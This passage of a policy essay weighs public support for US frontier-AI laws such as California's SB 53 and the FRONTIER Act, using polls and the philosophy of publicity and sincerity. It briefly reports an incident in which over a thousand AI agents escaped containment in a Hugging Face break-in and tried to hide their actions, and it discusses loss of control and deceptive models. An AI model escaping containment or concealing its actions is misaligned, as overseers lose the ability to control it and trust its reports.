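Job losses are outside the definition too. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old trucker in Minnesota, whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Losing his job to them would not count as physical injury or property damage. The trucks' software would probably not count as a frontier model either, since the law covers only models designed for general use.

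A frontier model must also have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 currently covers five to eight companies. A small company that trained its own companion chatbot would almost certainly not be among them, although its product might worry the parent more than any frontier developer's.

Legislators could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill in which "adverse" AI incidents include major harm to labour markets and civil liberties as well as loss of control. A law like that would give the parent and the trucker more of what they want, but it would require one regulator to understand both bioweapons and unemployment.

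The parent and the trucker would probably still accept SB 53, because it places almost no burden on them and doesn't stop the state from passing other laws for them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors from harmful AI content and regulate how businesses use AI, so the parent and the trucker could take their concerns to their state legislatures. But if the biosecurity expert thought the federal rules were too weak, her state could not add stronger duties in those areas.

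The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods could give smaller models dangerous abilities. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models might one day need further legislation.

The laws also differ on which incidents companies must report. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide what they were doing. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this clause would not have covered the break-in, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have. The federal FRONTIER Act does not require injury and would give the company 72 hours to report. Anyone who came to support AI rules because of the break-in would presumably prefer the federal bill.

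### Who makes the rules

The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is the best evidence on what kind of regulation people want. After reading a balanced description of benefits and risks, each respondent made nine choices between pairs of invented proposals, three each for AI at work, in policing and in war. They also rated every proposal from 1 to 7. The respondents included 2,012 Americans.

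The 12-point advantage for safety over innovation was about four times the advantage for government over technology companies, or for international over national rules. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. Allowing for this, roughly 60% chose safety when the other proposal aimed at innovation. By the same calculation, only about 53% chose government over companies.

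Sixty percent is well below the majorities of 80% or more in many American polls. One reason may be that respondents were choosing between two kinds of regulation and had to consider who would write the rules as well as what the rules were for. But even the less popular features received average ratings above the scale's midpoint. This suggests that many people who preferred one design would accept another, as the test requires.

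American respondents were among those who most clearly favoured safety. They preferred government to companies but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Across all seven countries, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Most legislators and senior regulators belong to this group, so they should be careful about assuming that the public weighs safety as they do.

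The experiment does not show whether people would accept SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Of the subjects it covered, war was the closest to catastrophic risk, and the phrase "people's safety against AI harms" could cover almost any harm. The proposals also gave no figures for how much innovation people would lose.

Americans disagree much more about who should regulate AI than about whether to develop it carefully. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that in the survey where eight in ten voters chose careful development, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. About six in ten chose some part of government, but no single regulator had the support of a third of voters. The near tie between Congress and the states is awkward for the FRONTIER Act, which would take much of the regulation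 of catastrophic risk away from the states.

### Who may block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in federal court. Trahan's revision would allow a pause whenever a developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. That would let officials act sooner but leave more to their judgement.

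Polls found strong support for a power of this kind. Eight in ten of Verasight's respondents supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll of January 2025 in which 73% chose safety requirements that included approval from a government board before release. Requiring permission for every advanced model would be stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But the main alternative in that poll was to leave all responsibility with users, and no option described a law that let most releases go ahead without approval.

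Supporters of a blocking power might change their minds when they learned who would hold it. The president appoints the Secretary of Commerce and can dismiss him, and in the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Some would worry that the Secretary would never use the power, and others that he would use it against companies the president disliked. These doubts wouldn't necessarily end their support, since people who preferred one regulator in the Fox News poll might still accept another. But a poll that names only "the federal government" can't measure these doubts.

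The FRONTIER Act also sets a standard of acceptable risk that few respondents are likely to have had in mind. Assessors would judge whether a company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each was. A model that would probably lead to a cure for a common cancer might therefore pass despite a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. This approach is defensible, and regulators approve medicines on similar reasoning, but someone who wants "safety standards" may expect a fixed limit that no benefit can override.

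### Who pays for which harm

In the AI Policy Institute's earlier poll, 73% of voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harm. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act rely mainly on penalties, which companies pay to the government rather than to victims. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations but gives injured people no new right to sue, though they can still sue under ordinary law.

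The parent would want a chatbot's maker to pay for harm to her son even if he were the only person harmed. The trucker would want compensation for lost wages even though the software had worked as intended, which is closer to unemployment insurance than to liability. The expert would have less use for a liability rule than either of them, because if a model helped kill a million people, damages of $7 million per death would come to $7 trillion, far more than an AI company could pay. She would do better to ask for strict precautions before release. A majority that supports "liability" can include all three, and the resulting law can still disappoint each of them.

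The FRONTIER Act would reduce liability in one respect, by barring lawsuits against a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. There is a good case for this immunity, because a firm that depends on assessment fees could not survive one such lawsuit, and few firms would take the work without protection. Still, many supporters of independent review might be surprised that an assessor who carelessly approved a deadly model would owe the victims nothing.

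### How long a pause lasts and what ends it

The state laws do not limit the pace of AI development, beyond the time companies need to write their plans and reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's first order against a model would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding each time. He would have to lift it once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

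Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and review procedures. Their summary gives no end date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in 2014. A similar schedule for AI would mean a pause of more than three years. An administration that disliked the pause might publish weak rules quickly and end it within months.

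The expert would rather keep the pause until researchers could show they knew how to control advanced AI, however long the agency took. The parent might be satisfied once Congress had passed good rules on chatbots for children. The trucker has the least reason to want the pause to end, since new rules on dangerous capabilities would not save his job.

Another of Sanders's Senate bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), deals with this problem by including several concerns in the condition for ending the moratorium. According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, construction could resume only after Congress had passed a law to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity from harmful AI products. That condition offers something to the parent, the trucker and the expert. It could also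 prolong the moratorium, because Congress would have to agree on all of these subjects.

Opposition to unregulated AI has probably grown. In the January 2025 poll that Transformer reported, 48% preferred a ban on developing more powerful AI to no regulation, and 18% preferred no regulation. By June 2026, the share preferring a ban had reached 63% on a similar question. These results give little support for an open-ended pause, however, because few voters chose even a temporary ban over mandatory standards.

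### A ban on superintelligence

The public more clearly opposes building superintelligence, but doesn't necessarily support the Sanders and Casar ban. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would have little or no control over it.

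The ban would cover much more than that. Its first definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably already meet this definition. A voter who opposes AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything might not want to ban the AI assistant she uses at work. The second definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the survey asked about and what most people seem to fear.

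People can also oppose a company's plan without wanting anyone imprisoned for it. The poll that Common Dreams reported found 68% support for the whole bill, which is better evidence than the Bryson Gillette result because it concerned actual legislation. But it doesn't show whether supporters would accept a definition that covered products already on sale.

### The costs that pollsters named

Several pollsters told respondents about drawbacks of AI safety rules. Quinnipiac and Gallup mentioned slower development, the AI Policy Institute mentioned slower innovation and too much government control, and Fox News mentioned competition with China.

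None of these questions included the length of a delay or the higher prices companies might charge to recover the cost of outside assessors. Someone who accepts "slower" development may be thinking of three weeks or of ten years. These omissions hardly matter for a law like SB 53, because publishing a safety plan costs little and causes little delay, but leaving out the length matters a great deal for a pause, because its drawbacks depend mostly on how long it lasts.

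### From the best-covered measure to the least

Disclosure and incident reporting have the firmest support. Verasight found that 89% favour publishing safety-test results for the most powerful systems, which is close to what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. More than four in ten of those supporters could drop out before the measure lost its majority. People who care mainly about children or jobs would gain little from these laws but would have hardly any reason to object.

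Independent audits come second. Respondents supported them just as strongly, but they wanted a review before release, while Illinois requires a yearly check on whether companies follow their own plans. Supporters may find that too weak, though few would prefer no audit. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would come closer to what people said they wanted. Immunity from lawsuits is the provision most likely to put them off.

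A power to stop a particular model ranks third. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and court review should reassure people who fear abuse, and with 80% support, the rule could lose many supporters and still keep a majority. The main uncertainty is whether people would trust the official in charge.

Liability is fourth, although the principle is popular. Voters who want companies to pay for harm disagree, often without knowing it, about which harms should count. A rule limited to catastrophes would leave out the cases most of them are likely to have in mind.

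A ban on superintelligence is fifth. It might keep most of its supporters if it covered only systems far beyond today's. But 58% support leaves little room for losses, and the definition Sanders and Casar propose could easily drive supporters away.

Existing support for AI safety rules is least likely to extend to an open-ended pause on advanced AI. A pause would impose the largest costs, for a period nobody can predict. When a pollster offered voters the choice, most preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban.

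## Whether the catastrophic purpose must be stated openly

Suppose a senator sponsors a law that requires independent tests of frontier models. She mainly wants to prevent a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, but all her advertisements are about chatbots and children, and a parent supports the law because of them. If the tests had nothing to do with children, the parent would have an obvious complaint. It is less clear that the parent would have a complaint if the tests did protect the parent's son and the senator had never mentioned her main reason.

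A law can have a mandate even if most of its supporters don't share its sponsors' main purpose, as long as they would still support it if they knew that purpose. The limited evidence suggests that most would, so sponsors probably have little to gain from hiding their purpose.

### The publicity condition

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) gives the example of a judge whose principle is that criminal defendants always lose. If he announced it, he would meet too much resistance to keep acting on it.

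Taken literally, Kant's test condemns too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that a police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, yet the raid is not unjust. The police could instead announce the more general principle that they sometimes keep the dates of raids secret, but almost any deception can pass the test if the principle is general enough. David Luban suggested a better solution in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). If publicity would defeat a plan, that is a sign of injustice only when people's reaction would rest at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafia has no such grounds for hiding from the police, so the need to keep the date secret does not suggest that the raid is unjust.

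In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that the people who choose the basic principles of a just society must assume that everyone will know those principles. This publicity condition rules out principles that work only if citizens misunderstand them. He later added that officials should sincerely believe that their stated reasons for using political power are sufficient.

Unlike Kant, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought an action could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and that it might be best to keep this doctrine secret too. Someone who expects AI to kill billions of people might similarly argue that a misleading advertisement does little harm compared with the good of a law that could save them. This is a serious argument for deceiving voters, but it doesn't show that the deceived voters authorised the law.

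Claims of a mandate therefore need their own version of the publicity condition. If people would stop supporting a law once they knew its main purpose, their support does not give it a mandate. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, but a mandate has to come from actual people, including those who reason badly. Suppose voters would abandon a testing law if they learned that its main purpose was to keep AI under human control, because they wrongly thought that humans could not lose control of it. By Luban's standard the law might still be just, but its sponsors could not claim a mandate from those voters.

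The condition applies to a law's purpose, not every motive of its sponsors. A senator may support testing because she wants to be re-elected, and nobody expects her to write that into the bill. The purpose matters more because it affects later decisions, such as which tests regulators develop first and which amendments the sponsors ask for next.

### When sponsors state the purpose

The main American laws and bills on frontier AI are fairly open about their purpose. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk, and Trahan began her list of proposals with it. If the parent reads the FRONTIER Act and supports it because she distrusts AI companies, nobody has deceived her about its purpose.

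Most supporters will not read the bill, however. Schwartzman distinguishes between making reasons available to anyone who looks for them and making sure people know them. Publishing a bill does only the first. That may be all sponsors owe the public, but it leaves open whether supporters who never read the bill would still want it if they knew its purpose.

### When sponsors stress a more popular reason

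Sponsors don't have to give every reason equal emphasis. Schwartzman describes a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers one, but his colleagues accept only the other, so he bases the court's opinion on that one and never mentions the first. He believes what he wrote, so he is sincere, though not completely candid. Schwartzman thinks he has done his duty by giving one reason he considers sufficient.

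Schwartzman bases the duty of sincerity on the idea that people who use the state's power over others owe them reasons they can understand and assess. This applies equally to legislators, although they bargain more than judges do and speak to more varied audiences.

By this standard, the senator may campaign on child safety if she believes child safety alone would justify the law. If she thinks the tests are too expensive for that purpose and worthwhile only because they might prevent a pandemic, her campaign is insincere even if every sentence is true. An advertisement for SB 53 about a teenager's suicide would be worse, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover incidents that kill only one person.

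She may also use reasons that matter more to her listeners than to her. In a chapter of Baiasu and Loriaux's *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations*, Enrico Zoffoli discusses Jonathan Quong's principle that a speaker should reasonably believe that her proposal is justified both to her and to her listener, and that the listener would be justified in accepting her arguments. The biosecurity expert can therefore tell the parent that tests will catch chatbots that encourage self-harm, even though she cares more about viruses. She can't tell the trucker that the tests will save his job if she expects them to take three weeks. Zoffoli thinks philosophers have overestimated the importance of sincerity, and that Quong's principle is too strict to be a firm requirement. Even without the principle, though, the expert shouldn't tell the trucker this, because she believes it is false.

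Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend a campaign of this kind. They want to mobilise the public against AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships, and expect this to help produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same institutions against larger dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single cause. They acknowledge that the campaign might produce only age limits for chatbots.

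The strategy is not deceptive in itself, since Trippenbach and colleagues published it and want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. But if Congress created an agency to protect children from chatbots, support for that agency would not automatically cover a later decision to let it halt frontier models. Sponsors would have to argue for that power separately.

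They should also answer plainly when asked about their main purpose. In a story Schwartzman retells, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. His answer was true but meant to mislead them, which was fair enough when they were hunting him. A senator has no such excuse if she is asked whether her bill is about bioweapons and replies only that it will keep families safe. Since most voters will never get to question her, she should also state the purpose in the bill or its official summary, where journalists and opponents can find it.

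### When sponsors conceal it

Some people would reply that a hidden motive doesn't invalidate a law whose text is public. Anyone can read what the law requires and argue against it, and legislators vote on the text. The legal philosopher Martin Golding similarly thought that a judge's decision was justified if it was well reasoned, whether or not the judge believed the reasoning. American courts often take this view of legislation. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man who had burned his draft card argued that Congress had made this a crime to silence protesters. The Supreme Court upheld the law and refused to strike it down over an alleged motive, partly because members of Congress vote for the same law for different reasons.

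This reply is convincing about whether a law is valid, which depends on procedure, but much weaker about whether it has a mandate, which depends on what people would accept. A law's public text can also leave out things voters might want to know. If a bill required "safety tests" and left regulators to choose them, voters could not tell whether the tests would cover self-harm, bioweapons or both.

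Schwartzman replies to Golding that people can't check reasons they never hear. If the senator says her tests are meant to protect children when she is relying on a forecast about bioweapons, biologists will have no reason to examine the forecast and point out its mistakes. Concealment could also defeat her purpose, because regulators who looked up the debates in Congress would find speeches about children and might reasonably spend most of the testing budget on risks to children.

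Officials who give false reasons can also lose in court. In 2018, the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that this reason was contrived and sent the decision back to him. The census went ahead without the question. But the Court also said that officials may have unstated reasons in addition to a genuine one, which is close to Schwartzman's view of judges. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend AI models, and a court could set aside a suspension the government needed if the Secretary's explanation for it was dishonest.

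Concealment doesn't always destroy a mandate. If the parent would have supported the law had she known its purpose, the senator has treated her badly but still has her permission. The senator can't claim to be following her instructions, however, because she never had the chance to ask for protection against a pandemic.

Some secrecy is also compatible with a mandate. Evaluators shouldn't publish the exact questions they use to test whether a model can help design a virus, since developers could train models to pass and terrorists might learn from them. As with the police raid, the government can keep the details secret and still say openly that it tests for this danger.

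Voters may be more suspicious of a hidden commercial motive than of a hidden aim of preventing catastrophe. Many of Verasight's respondents suspected that rules proposed by the AI industry mainly benefit the companies, and Anthropic helps fund the campaign for stronger safeguards. Many supporters of a testing law would probably abandon it if it turned out to be a way to burden smaller competitors. Sponsors who want to show that public support would survive disclosure should therefore be as open about their funding as about their fear of catastrophe.

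### Whether support survives disclosure

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 78% chose mandatory standards after reading that the standards were meant to guard against bioweapons and loss of control. This suggests that sponsors can state the catastrophic purpose and keep a large majority. But the institute reported no matching question that left these dangers out, so support might have been higher or lower if the question hadn't mentioned them. Its question on international standards mentioned the same dangers, and far fewer respondents supported those standards. Naming catastrophic risk evidently doesn't guarantee a large majority, and voters may have cared more about the measure itself and the alternative offered.

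Focus groups provide some evidence about people who hear the argument about catastrophe and don't believe it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. The first script warned of catastrophic risks and cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported all six policies tested, including government tests, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

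For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and began to find catastrophic risks plausible. So openness about the purpose may even win support if sponsors can point to a real incident. Engagious gives no figures for any of this and doesn't say how many people took part. Focus groups can show how people react to an argument, but not how many voters would react that way.

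The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues seems at first to point the other way. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was also the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

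This is good evidence that a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement shouldn't make it about extinction, but weak evidence that people would turn against a law if they learned it was meant to prevent catastrophe. The method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if people find them all persuasive. The question was also about taking action, and someone who wouldn't write to her senator about extinction may still support a law meant to prevent it.

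The better result for weapons matters too, because much of catastrophic-risk policy is about weapons. A sponsor of SB 53 could truthfully say, without mentioning extinction, that the law is meant to stop AI from helping terrorists build a biological weapon. The law also covers loss of control, so she should mention that too when she explains the whole law. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made loss of control a more persuasive theme.

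### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only the stated purpose of an AI rule. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, and Battiston and colleagues ran survey experiments on what people want the government to do about AI, but they focused mainly on economic concerns.

A split-sample experiment on a law's purpose could also test the publicity condition if some people learned the main purpose only after they had answered. Everyone would see the same law, which would require tests for both harm to children and help with bioweapons, at the same cost. Researchers would divide people at random into four groups:

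- One group would read only the law.
- Another would also read that its sponsors mainly wanted to protect children.
- Another would read that the sponsors mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe.
- The last group would read about children and give an answer, then learn that the sponsors' main purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, and answer again.

Suppose support was 75% among people who read about children and 73% among those who read about catastrophe, but fell to 60% in the last group after the disclosure. People would be objecting to the concealment much more than to the purpose. If instead support was only 45% among those who read about catastrophe from the start, the law would fail the publicity condition, and its sponsors could not cite the 75% as evidence of a mandate.

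The experiment would need more people than an ordinary poll. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 75% to 70%, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 in all. A poll of 1,000 people split into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. Researchers could also ask people to sign a real petition for the law, as Battiston and colleagues did on Change.org, since a signature shows more commitment than an answer to a pollster.
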